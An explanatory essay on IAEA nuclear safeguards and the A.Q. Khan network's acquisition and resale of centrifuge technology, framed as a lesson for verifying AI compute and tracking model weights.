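# Nuclear Safeguards, the A.Q. Khan Network and AI Compute Verification

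## Enriched uranium, nuclear safeguards and AI model weights

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspections and surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. From the 1980s to 2003, while IAEA inspectors were counting uranium and plutonium, a network under the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs and components to Libya, Iran and North Korea. It also sold Libya weapon drawings. By 1992 all three buyers had joined the treaty that bars most countries from having nuclear weapons and had inspection agreements with the IAEA.

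People who want international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) now study this history because they need a way to check compliance. A leading proposal is to account for the specialised chips on which developers build large models. Nuclear safeguards and chip accounting are both forms of production monitoring, in which inspectors watch the places and inputs that anyone making a nuclear weapon or a large AI model would need. Production monitoring may miss a transfer, in which someone buys, is given or steals the design, a component or the finished product, because the transfer may not involve those places. How far the nuclear case applies to AI depends on what the inspectors measured and what a thief of an AI model would take.

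### Why the material is the hard part

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain the explosive chain reaction of a bomb, and enrichment raises its share. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%. The IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched from 20% upwards, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. Plutonium, the other bomb material, hardly occurs in nature, so a state has to produce it in a reactor and then extract it chemically from intensely radioactive fuel.

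Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, calls getting weapon-usable material the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and bomb design and assembly relatively simple. Spending on the Manhattan Project is consistent with this. The United States spent roughly $1.9 billion on the project by the end of 1945. More than four fifths went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons.

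The difficulty with uranium is that both isotopes are the same element. They react alike, so ordinary chemistry will not pull them apart, and the only handle is a mass difference of about 1%. A gas centrifuge exploits it. Operators convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that turns to gas with gentle heating, and feed it into a thin cylinder, the rotor, which spins in a vacuum with a wall speed of several hundred metres per second. The spin presses the heavier molecules slightly harder against the wall, so gas near the axis becomes a little richer in uranium-235. At equilibrium, the isotope ratio at the axis exceeds the ratio at the wall by the factor

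exp(ΔM·v² / 2RT)

where ΔM is the mass difference (0.003 kg per mole), v the wall speed, R the gas constant and T the temperature. At 400 metres per second and room temperature the factor is about 1.10. At 500 it is about 1.16. Speed pays, and the strength of the rotor limits speed, which is why the metal matters so much: of the two Pakistani machines that Khan's network sold, the P-1 has an aluminium rotor and the later P-2 a rotor of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. A slow vertical circulation inside the rotor multiplies the effect along its length, and small scoops draw off enriched gas at one end and depleted gas at the other.

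A single centrifuge still enriches uranium only slightly, so engineers pipe centrifuges together in a cascade, a series of stages. Each stage sends its enriched gas to the next stage and its depleted gas back to the previous one. Within a stage, many centrifuges run in parallel to handle the flow. If each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.2, it takes about ten stages to enrich natural uranium to 4% uranium-235, and about thirty more to reach 90%.

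The number of stages is a misleading measure of the work, because most of the gas goes through the lower stages, where the machines must remove a lot of uranium-238 to gain a little uranium-235. To obtain 25 kg of uranium-235 in 90% enriched uranium, a plant that leaves 0.3% in its waste needs around six tonnes of natural uranium and 5,400 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. A thousand machines that each supply five units a year would finish in about thirteen months. Roughly three quarters of the effort goes into raising the enrichment from 0.7% to 4%, the level used in ordinary reactor fuel, and the same machines can do the rest. The IAEA's founders knew about this overlap. The 1965 safeguards system, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), begins from the premise that peaceful nuclear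 technology and the technology for weapon materials are closely coupled.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty asks

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It recognizes five members, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, as nuclear-weapon states, and they keep their arsenals. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article II bars these states from making or acquiring nuclear weapons and from seeking or receiving help in making them. Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and no clause bans enrichment.

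India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA inspects only particular items in those countries, under separate agreements, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. Pakistan, Khan's home country, was therefore outside the main safeguards system the entire time his network operated.

Article II prohibits much more than the safeguards under Article III verify. A member that buys a bomb drawing breaks Article II, but safeguards exist "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" to weapons, and a drawing contains no nuclear material. In *The Safeguards Statement for 2004*, the IAEA described its authority to verify the absence of weapons-development work as very limited.

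### A comprehensive safeguards agreement, step by step

Before the NPT, safeguards applied to single installations or particular consignments, usually because a supplier had insisted on them. The treaty called for safeguards on all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, which the old rules could not cover, according to an account in the IAEA's *Bulletin*. So the IAEA's Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee in April 1970. Vestergaard's *The History of the Starting Point* (2016) reports that representatives of about 50 countries met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971. They produced the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Each non-nuclear-weapon state negotiates its own comprehensive safeguards agreement from this model.

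Paragraph 28 gives the aim: "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or to purposes unknown, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use. The other two terms have numbers behind them. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the IAEA cannot exclude a bomb being made. It includes an allowance for losses in manufacture, so it is not the same as a critical mass. Timeliness depends on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. In its safeguards glossary of 2022, the IAEA gives these values:

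| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium, as metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium, as a pure compound | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |

The conversion times pessimistically assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the processes and has the rest of the bomb ready. IAEA planners therefore allowed for secret factories. They planned to guard the known material closely enough that a secret factory would have no material to process.

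**Declaration.** The state must send the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Iran's agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), so its report was due by the end of June. The IAEA draws up an inventory from the initial report. The state then keeps the inventory current by reporting every change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurs, and by reporting again after each physical stocktaking.

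The state also gives the IAEA design information for each facility: its purpose, capacity, location and general layout, the path that material takes through it, and the operator's accounting procedures. The IAEA uses this information to divide the facility into material balance areas, which are zones small enough for staff to measure everything that enters and leaves, and to choose the strategic points where inspectors will take measurements or install equipment.

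Paragraph 42 requires the state to provide this description "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility. The Subsidiary Arrangements, a technical annex between the IAEA and the state, set the actual deadline. Until the IAEA changed its standard wording in the 1990s, that deadline was normally 180 days before the facility first received nuclear material. A state could spend several years choosing a site, building the halls and installing thousands of centrifuges without having to tell the IAEA until six months before the first uranium arrived. The rule suited a system designed to account for nuclear material, since an empty plant has none to count. But it also meant that an unannounced enrichment plant under construction was not necessarily a violation.

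**Inspections.** Inspectors verify the initial report through ad hoc inspections and may go wherever it indicates that material is present. Once the Subsidiary Arrangements are in place, routine inspections begin, and inspectors have access only to the agreed strategic points and the records. The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for most others, although it may make some routine visits unannounced. At the strategic points, inspectors compare records with reports, count items, weigh containers and take samples for analysis.

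They rarely measure everything. For a store of N similar containers, the number to check is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to collect a significant quantity. With 100 drums that each hold 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, D is 5. For a 90% chance of picking at least one empty drum, inspectors must open 37.

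A special inspection can go beyond the agreed points if the IAEA considers the state's information inadequate. But the two must consult first, and the IAEA gets the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the Board of Governors can call on the state to act without delay.

**Seals and cameras.** Between visits, inspectors rely on equipment. A seal closes a container or door with a loop of wire or optical fibre, so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. Some seals carry unique markings that inspectors can compare later, and newer ones contain electronics that log each opening. Cameras and radiation monitors cover the places through which material would have to pass. These measures preserve what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, so inspectors do not have to remeasure the same drum at every visit. If a seal is broken, they measure the material again, because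 the break alone does not prove theft. Surveillance does not extend to the country at large. In a paper for its 1989 General Conference, the IAEA described its inspection goals as mainly accountancy, which meant confirming in good time that a facility's records were correct.

### The material balance

For every material balance area, the operator periodically closes the books, usually about once a year, with this calculation:

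material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Closing stock is the amount staff measure. In a store of sealed items, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In a plant that handles gas, powder or liquid, the difference is almost never zero, because scales and laboratory analyses have errors and some material sticks to pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure.

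A hypothetical plant makes research-reactor fuel from highly enriched uranium, and each of its four measurements has a standard error of 0.5%.

| | Uranium-235 (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 | 1.00 |
| Receipts | 300 | 1.50 |
| Shipments | 296 | 1.48 |
| Closing stock | 200 | 1.00 |
| Unaccounted for | 4 | 2.54 |

The last error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other four. The usual test is whether the missing amount is more than two or three standard errors from zero, which here means more than 5.1 or 7.6 kg, so a missing 4 kg passes. A stricter test would cause more false alarms. Even at two standard errors, a plant that had diverted nothing would set off the alarm about once in 22 balances.

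If a thief takes a whole significant quantity in one year, the gap is 25 kg, ten times the standard error and too large to miss. Slow theft is harder to detect. If the 4 kg really is being stolen every year, the thief has 28 kg after seven years, enough for a weapon by the IAEA's measure. Inspectors add up the balances over time to catch this, but how well that works depends on the kind of measurement error. Random errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the seven-year total is only about 6 kg, and a 28 kg loss is clear. If each scale is instead off by a constant amount, the errors add up every year. The standard error is then about 15 kg, and a 28 kg loss is still within two standard errors.

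A plant's size has a similar effect. In a plant with stocks and flows twenty times as large and the same 0.5% precision, the standard error of one year's balance would be about 51 kg, or two significant quantities. A thief can also falsify the books so that they balance, and then only the inspectors' own measurements will reveal the loss. The IAEA has worked on these weaknesses for decades, but they all concern uranium that somebody has entered in the books, and the books cannot show that uranium is missing if it was never recorded.

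### What a state had to report, and what it did not

States generally had to report nuclear material that crossed their borders. Imported uranium that was pure enough for fuel or enrichment, such as UF6, came under the full procedures, so the state had to add it to the inventory and report the change. The state also had to give advance notice of imports above one "effective kilogram", a weighted unit equal to about 1.2 kg of 90% enriched uranium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. A shipment of a tonne or two of natural UF6 therefore needed no advance notice, but the state still had to report it afterwards. For less processed material such as yellowcake, the concentrate that uranium mills produce, the state only had to tell the IAEA the quantity and composition, and did not have to report even that if the import was for non-nuclear purposes.

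Centrifuges were another matter. In INFCIRC/153 a "facility" is a reactor, an enrichment plant or another installation of that sort, or a place where people customarily use more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. A workshop that turns rotors on a lathe does not qualify. The duties of a state under a comprehensive agreement alone, before the reforms of the 1990s, came to this:

| What the state acquired or did | Duty to tell the IAEA |
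|---|---|
| Imported UF6 or enriched uranium | Yes |
| Imported yellowcake for nuclear use | Yes, quantity and composition |
| Built an enrichment plant | Yes, but normally only 180 days before material arrived |
| Fed even a little UF6 into a test centrifuge | Yes, as a use of nuclear material |
| Imported rotors, bearings, motors or special steel | In general, no |
| Bought centrifuge drawings | In general, no |
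| Sent engineers abroad for training | In general, no |
| Made centrifuge parts, or spun a machine empty | In general, no |

Even for nuclear material, the system relied on the importer's honesty. The IAEA matches the shipments one state reports against the receipts another reports, which should reveal an import missing from one side. But matching requires two reports, and Pakistan had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the buyer might be the only party with a clear duty to report a sale from there.

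Suppliers had rules about equipment, but these were separate from safeguards. From 1974 a group of NPT members called the Zangger Committee published a "trigger list" of items, such as specially designed enrichment equipment, that its members would export only if the recipient accepted safeguards on the material involved. In January 1978 a partly overlapping group sent the IAEA common guidelines, which appear in the agency's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). The IAEA belongs to neither group. National officials decided on export licences, and obtaining parts elsewhere or under a false description did not by itself oblige a buyer to report to the IAEA.

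### Why the designers chose to count material

The focus on material was mostly deliberate, and some of the reasons were good, though in hindsight it looks like an oversight. No state can make a nuclear bomb without fissile material. Uranium and plutonium are also, as Baker points out, relatively rare, and they emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Steel tubes are neither rare nor radioactive. Many of the tools and alloys used to make centrifuges also have ordinary industrial uses, so tracking them all would have required inspectors to audit much of a country's engineering industry.

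Enrichment and fuel manufacture were also competitive businesses, and countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would pass their methods to rivals in the nuclear-weapon states, which had no duty to accept inspections. Many provisions of INFCIRC/153 reflect this concern. The IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs, must protect industrial secrets, and must be prepared to examine sensitive designs on the state's premises instead of taking copies away. A state can also request a separate accounting zone around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors measure the material entering and leaving without learning how the process works. Secrecy around centrifuges also served nonproliferation, because an inspector who learned how to build one would himself be a proliferation risk.

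The negotiators also limited the cost and intrusiveness of safeguards. Routine inspections were to be as few and as short as they could be while remaining effective, with a ceiling of 50 inspector-days a year for a reactor. A government could reject individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany the ones it accepted. Developing countries had long been suspicious of inspections, which they saw, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA, as an attempt by the great powers to restrict access to nuclear technology. The agency carried out its first inspection only in 1962, five years after its founding. If the negotiators had asked for the right to search any workshop in any country, they might well have failed to reach an agreement.

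The technology of the time probably made the bargain look safer than it was. In 1970, most of the world's enriched uranium came from gaseous diffusion plants, which were enormous and used as much electricity as a city. Few people expected a middle-sized country to hide one. A centrifuge plant is much smaller and uses a small fraction of the power.

Whether INFCIRC/153 ever confined inspectors to declared sites is still disputed. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors said publicly that they could verify only what Iraq had declared. Paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 refers to the agency's right and obligation to ensure safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities, and *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* treats the inspectors' view as a misconception that a study of the negotiating history was meant to correct. The wording supports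 that reading, but the inspectors had a point about practice, because their routine access ended at the agreed strategic points and they had few means of learning where else to look. The IAEA acknowledged that its system had focused mainly on declared material and activities until the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. Even in 2004 the IAEA held that a comprehensive agreement without the Additional Protocol, a later supplement that widens declarations and access, did not give it a sufficient technical basis to conclude that a country had no undeclared activities.

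### Weights, training and inference

The end product of AI development is a file of weights, up to trillions of learned numbers that determine how a large model turns an input into an output. Training produces these weights. A program works through a vast body of text or other data, makes predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question, and does not change the weights. Both require compute, or computing power for AI, which is measured in chips or total arithmetic operations (FLOP).

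Training is by far the larger single undertaking. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or nearly three months on 40,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second. The size of such a project makes chips attractive to verifiers, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests data-centre hardware inventories as a counterpart to the IAEA's lists of nuclear material.

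At two bytes per weight, the model produced by those three months of training takes up two terabytes. It fits on a single commercial disk, and a ten-gigabit connection could send it in under half an hour. Whoever receives the file can run the model on a few dozen chips, though serving millions of users would take many more. The recipient doesn't need to repeat the training, because the weights already contain its results. The original owner still has the weights after they are copied.

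## How the Khan network obtained and sold centrifuge technology

In the 1970s, A.Q. Khan took copies of centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. He grew up in Bhopal, moved to Pakistan in 1952 and went to Europe in 1961 to study metallurgy. In May 1972, with a new doctorate from the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, he took a job at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory. FDO worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. FDO wanted Khan to help strengthen the metal parts of centrifuges so that the machines could spin faster.

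### What Khan took, and who noticed

*A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) dates Khan's first visit to the Urenco enrichment plant at Almelo to 8 May 1972, within a week of his starting work at FDO. He had no clearance for the plant, but he returned many times with his employer's consent. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a Norwegian defence research report, states that FDO had obtained a limited clearance for him partly on the grounds that his wife was Dutch, though she was in fact a Dutch-speaking South African with a British passport.

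That clearance covered only documents marked "restricted", according to a British government file summarised in *Part 1* (2021), the first post in a blog series on Khan. Through a misunderstanding, managers also gave him secret documents. A joint commission of the Urenco partners was supposed to approve any outsider who worked on the project. A security officer who had failed to inform the commission later had to retire. Late in 1974 the Almelo plant needed German documents on two centrifuges, the G-1 and the G-2, translated into Dutch. The G-2 was then the most advanced design in existence. Khan had the papers for 16 days without supervision. He also took documents home, where his wife helped translate them, and staff saw him in the production area with a writing pad.

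By that time Khan had Pakistan in mind as a buyer. India had tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. According to Breivik and Toft, the reply was that Pakistan would want him but that he should stay where he was and learn more. They found no evidence that Pakistan had planted him at FDO.

Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975, supposedly on holiday, with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Accounts differ on which designs he had, but most include the G-2, which became the model for Pakistan's P-2. The Dutch radio programme VPRO Argos reported in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005) that he had also taken much more advanced Dutch technology, and that the government had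 kept this from parliament since 1979. This was a later Dutch design called the 4-M. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, an online archive of Dutch nuclear documents, officials had concluded by July 1979 that Khan had obtained parts of it, but the public version of their report omitted the 4-M.

The supplier list may have been as valuable as the drawings, because a country with little precision industry also has to know who can make the parts. Pakistan began seeking parts before Khan left the Netherlands. In August 1975, S.A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors.

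Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, said that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a review of how the state had treated him, reconstructs his warnings. In 1975 he twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. He made a detailed report only in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, to the parent company's directors and an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service. FDO dismissed Veerman in 1978, ostensibly for lack of work, and the Dutch whistleblowers' authority did not recognise him as a whistleblower until 2020.

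In October 1975, while Khan was still in the Netherlands, FDO moved him off enrichment work at the authorities' insistence. Breivik and Toft connect this to suspicious questions he had asked at a trade show in Switzerland. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, an account from the period, reports that plant officials caught him with secret papers he had not been assigned. The BVD also opened an inquiry, but nobody arrested him.

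Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, claimed in 2005 that the Dutch held off arresting Khan in 1975 and again in 1986 because the American Central Intelligence Agency wanted to watch him and learn more (Expatica, *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go*, 2005). In Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, Lubbers paraphrases the Americans as wanting all the information but not the man in custody. The US State Department declined to discuss the claim. Other intelligence officials have told reporters much the same about Khan's later trips to the Netherlands, which makes the claim more credible for the 1980s than for 1975. The British file indicates that nobody grasped how serious the matter was until 1979. In January 1980 a member of parliament asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain. She replied that a Dutch working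 party had examined how far officials had understood what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980).

Dutch prosecutors opened a criminal inquiry in 1981, and in November 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence of nuclear espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. He appealed on the ground that he had never received a proper summons, and the conviction was overturned on that procedural ground in 1985. Prosecutors did not try again because, according to Laufer, Pakistani security made it impossible to serve him with papers and they could not obtain the documents he had taken. Khan treated the outcome as proof of innocence and maintained that everything he had used was already public. The criminal file has since disappeared. An inspection in 2005 concluded that the court had probably destroyed it under its normal rules, but the judge who sentenced him linked its disappearance to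 Lubbers's story, according to reporters quoted in Dawn.

### From buying parts to selling them

In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan control of Pakistan's enrichment programme and a laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, that later became Khan Research Laboratories. Pakistan could not make most of what a centrifuge plant needs, so Khan had to import it. His agents set up dummy companies in Europe and bought items one at a time. Two Dutch firms delivered 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes of maraging steel, or 6,500 according to *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague. Dutch officials had asked the firms not to export the tubes, but no regulation forbade it. The export rules apparently did not cover drawings either. Hansard records a British minister telling parliament after the affair that the Dutch intended to add documents about controlled technology to their export control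 list.

Britain and the United States found traces of secret Pakistani buying organisations in late 1978 and campaigned quietly to block them, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. The two governments were looking for goods on their way into Pakistan.

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began to order twice as many components as Pakistan's own programme required. According to Laufer, Khan's laboratory was replacing the P-1 centrifuge with the faster P-2, so it had old P-1 parts to dispose of, and it bought extra P-2 parts to resell through the channels that had brought them in. Western intelligence services missed the shift to exporting because they assumed that everything Khan bought was for Kahuta. The shift was easy for Khan because he already had the suppliers, front companies, shipping routes and false papers,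 and mainly needed a different delivery address.

Iran was the first important customer, from about 1987, and much of what it bought was second-hand. The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) includes an account of one such sale by B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air-conditioning equipment to his laboratory. Tahir told investigators that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to forward two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. He said the Iranians paid about $3 million in United Arab Emirates dirhams, delivered in two briefcases to the Dubai flat where Khan stayed.

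Khan was open about having expertise to offer. From 1987 his laboratory published papers on centrifuge construction with details that Western governments kept classified, and at an arms fair in Karachi in 2000 its staff handed out brochures for nuclear technology. Albright and Hinderstein (2006) report in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that by the late 1990s customers could get centrifuges, the means to make more of them, and a weapon design from one organisation. They think Khan acted partly for money and partly out of pan-Islamic feeling and contempt for Western controls.

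The network was mostly a circle of acquaintances. Several of the middlemen had known Khan since the 1970s or 1980s, and some had already been investigated for supplying Pakistan. Tahir called it a loose network without a head or a deputy head. This description served his interests, since others have identified him as its chief organiser and money man, but it fits the way the network handled its largest order fairly well.

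### One order, from request to delivery

*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the IAEA's closing report on the Libyan programme, records that Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and that Libya declined because the project was beyond its industrial capacity. A 1991 deal produced little. Libya renewed contact in 1995, and from 1997 Khan and Tahir met the head of a Libyan delegation in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai. Two sample P-2 centrifuges arrived from Pakistan in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000 more, soon raised the number to 10,000, and asked for the accompanying piping, pumps, power supplies and feed equipment. It also ordered a machine shop, called Workshop 1001, so that it could make parts itself.

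None of this obliged anyone to inform the IAEA, since Libya was buying machinery and Pakistan, which sent the samples, was outside the NPT.

A P-2 has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. Khan's associates decided to have them made outside Pakistan and divided the work so that no workshop produced a whole machine. The IAEA named 13 countries in which businesses or individuals had made or shipped equipment for Libya: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The list shows where suppliers worked and does not accuse their governments. The Malaysian police and Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, an article from 2005, identify who was to supply some of the main pieces:

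| Place | Supplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) | Casings, flanges and other stationary aluminium parts |
| Singapore | Bikar Metal, a German firm's subsidiary | 300 tonnes of aluminium bar and tube for SCOPE |
| Turkey | Several workshops | Motors, power supplies and ring magnets |
| South Africa | Tradefin Engineering | Equipment to feed UF6 into the centrifuges and withdraw it |
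| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner, an engineer | Safety valves and other components, by Tahir's account |
| Spain and Italy | Various firms | Machine tools and a furnace for Workshop 1001 |

The Malaysian part of the order is the best documented. In 2001 Tahir offered SCOPE, a precision-engineering firm with about 30 permanent staff, a contract for what he described as oil and gas components. The contract was worth about 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million at the time), though several later accounts mistakenly give it as $13 million. It covered around 25,000 parts at less than $140 each, and neither the price nor the work would have seemed odd to a shop that makes car parts.

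Tahir also supplied technical expertise through Urs Tinner, Friedrich's son, who worked at the factory as a consultant from April 2002. Tinner imported and installed lathes and machining centres, some through a Swiss company owned by his brother Marco. Staff told the police that he took back each drawing when a component was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and that he erased the drawings from the factory's computers. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

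IAEA inspectors had no reason to visit SCOPE. Malaysia had a safeguards agreement, but the factory handled no nuclear material, and the aluminium was not on any control list. Even a visit might have achieved little. When the police later showed photographs of the parts to specialists at Malaysia's atomic energy licensing board, the specialists said they could not tell what the parts were for without more of the assembly. Many centrifuge components are dual-use, meaning that they or very similar items also have ordinary industrial uses.

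The Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. They reasoned that the NPT covered nuclear material and not equipment, that Malaysia had not signed the Additional Protocol, and that its atomic energy act did not mention the parts SCOPE had made. The first reason was overstated, because Article III of the treaty also forbids members to supply specially designed enrichment equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material it processes. But each government has to enforce this through its own export laws, and Malaysia's had a gap. The case was also awkward for the police because the prime minister's son held a stake in SCOPE's parent company (Taipei Times, 2008). American officials reportedly doubted that the firm had known nothing.

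SCOPE shipped its parts to a trading company in Dubai in four batches between December 2002 and August 2003. On Tinner's instructions, an earlier consignment had gone to a different Dubai firm from the one named on the paperwork. The whole operation depended on Dubai, where Tahir's computer business served as a front for shipments and money, and goods passing through the free trade zone faced few meaningful checks. Workers in Dubai repacked the goods and sent them on to Libya. The supplier's government therefore saw an export to a buyer in Dubai, with a certificate naming a false end-user, and had no document that mentioned Libya. One of the last of these consignments was aboard the *BBC China*, the ship that Western governments diverted to Italy in October 2003.

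Weak laws explain only some of the network's suppliers. South Africa and Turkey both belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting governments whose guidelines date from 1978. Albright and Hinderstein argue that membership helped the network, because companies in those two countries could buy from other member states with almost no questions about end use. The network also ordered goods with specifications just below those on control lists, or in quantities just too small to trigger a review. Some suppliers also knew what their equipment was for, including Johan Meyer of Tradefin, who admitted to prosecutors that his was for an enrichment plant.

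Libya reportedly paid more than $100 million in total, but Tahir said that Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer living in Switzerland, failed to obtain pipes from South Africa that Libya had already paid for. The price also covered training. According to Tahir, the British businessman Peter Griffin arranged for seven or eight Libyan technicians to go to Spain twice for courses on running a lathe for Workshop 1001. British and Emirati investigators looked into Griffin and his son but did not prosecute. Libya had no duty to declare the lathe or the courses.

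Libya should have declared one delivery from the network, about two tonnes of UF6 that it received in 2000 and 2001, but it kept the material off its inventory. Tahir said Khan had told him that the UF6 came by air from Pakistan; the IAEA traced the route of the cylinders but could not confirm their origin. If Pakistan was the supplier, it had no clear duty to report the sale. The agency's later list of everything that Libya had illegally failed to report includes the UF6, other uranium compounds and late design information for a pilot centrifuge plant, but not the purchase of centrifuges.

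### Drawings become files

Khan needed a photographer to copy technical information in the 1970s, but thirty years later his associates had scanners and hard disks. The IAEA ended its 2008 report on Libya by warning that much of the network's sensitive information "existed in electronic form, enabling easier use and dissemination". This included centrifuge designs and information on the design of nuclear weapons, which the agency found more disturbing.

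Libya's weapon documents were on paper, and it reportedly handed them over in two plastic bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. Albright and Hinderstein describe nearly complete drawings for a warhead that China had tested in 1966. The IAEA put the papers under seal, but it also learned that members of the network had access to substantial information on making a weapon. Some had documents on converting, casting and machining highly enriched uranium and on testing weapon components that were more up to date than a related document inspectors had found in Iran.

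The IAEA did not say how many copies existed or claim to have found them all. It probably could not have done either, because copying a file removes nothing that a material balance would show as missing, and the person who made the copy can delete the record of it. Albright and Hinderstein regard the network's "virtual library" of designs and manufacturing manuals as the key to its success, and they warned in 2006 that it could become the core of a new network. Several national investigations started slowly, which gave members time to destroy papers and hide files.

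### Who in Pakistan knew

On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television to having sold nuclear technology and said he had acted without government authorisation. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him at once and placed him under house arrest. Pakistan has never let foreign investigators question him, and the IAEA had to submit its questions in writing. Khan later retracted the confession, and he left house arrest in 2009, as Dawn reports.

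The government's version has some support. The state had let Khan buy what he liked for his laboratory, use cargo planes and move goods in and out without customs inspection, so that he could smuggle things into the country. Musharraf said that most of what Khan sold was knowledge, which nobody could have detected in transit, and that the United States gave him no evidence until autumn 2003. Civilian leaders were also ill-informed at times. When Benazir Bhutto was prime minister, the army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, refused her access to Khan's laboratory.

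Beg is also the main reason to doubt that Khan acted alone. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, recalled Beg telling him in 1990 that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran if it did not get enough American support. Robert Oakley, then the American ambassador, said that in 1991 Beg described an understanding that Iran would provide oil and conventional weapons in return for nuclear help. Beg calls Rowen's story a lie, but he has acknowledged that Khan told him about a transfer of used centrifuges and assured him they were outdated. Khan has said that people close to Bhutto pressed him to sell to Iran, and also that army officers approved the transfers.

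The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) quotes a finding, from declassified American documents, that an illegal network had Islamabad's "approval, protection, and funding". That network was buying for Pakistan's own programme, which the government had strong reasons to support, so the finding does not show that the government also approved sales to Libya.

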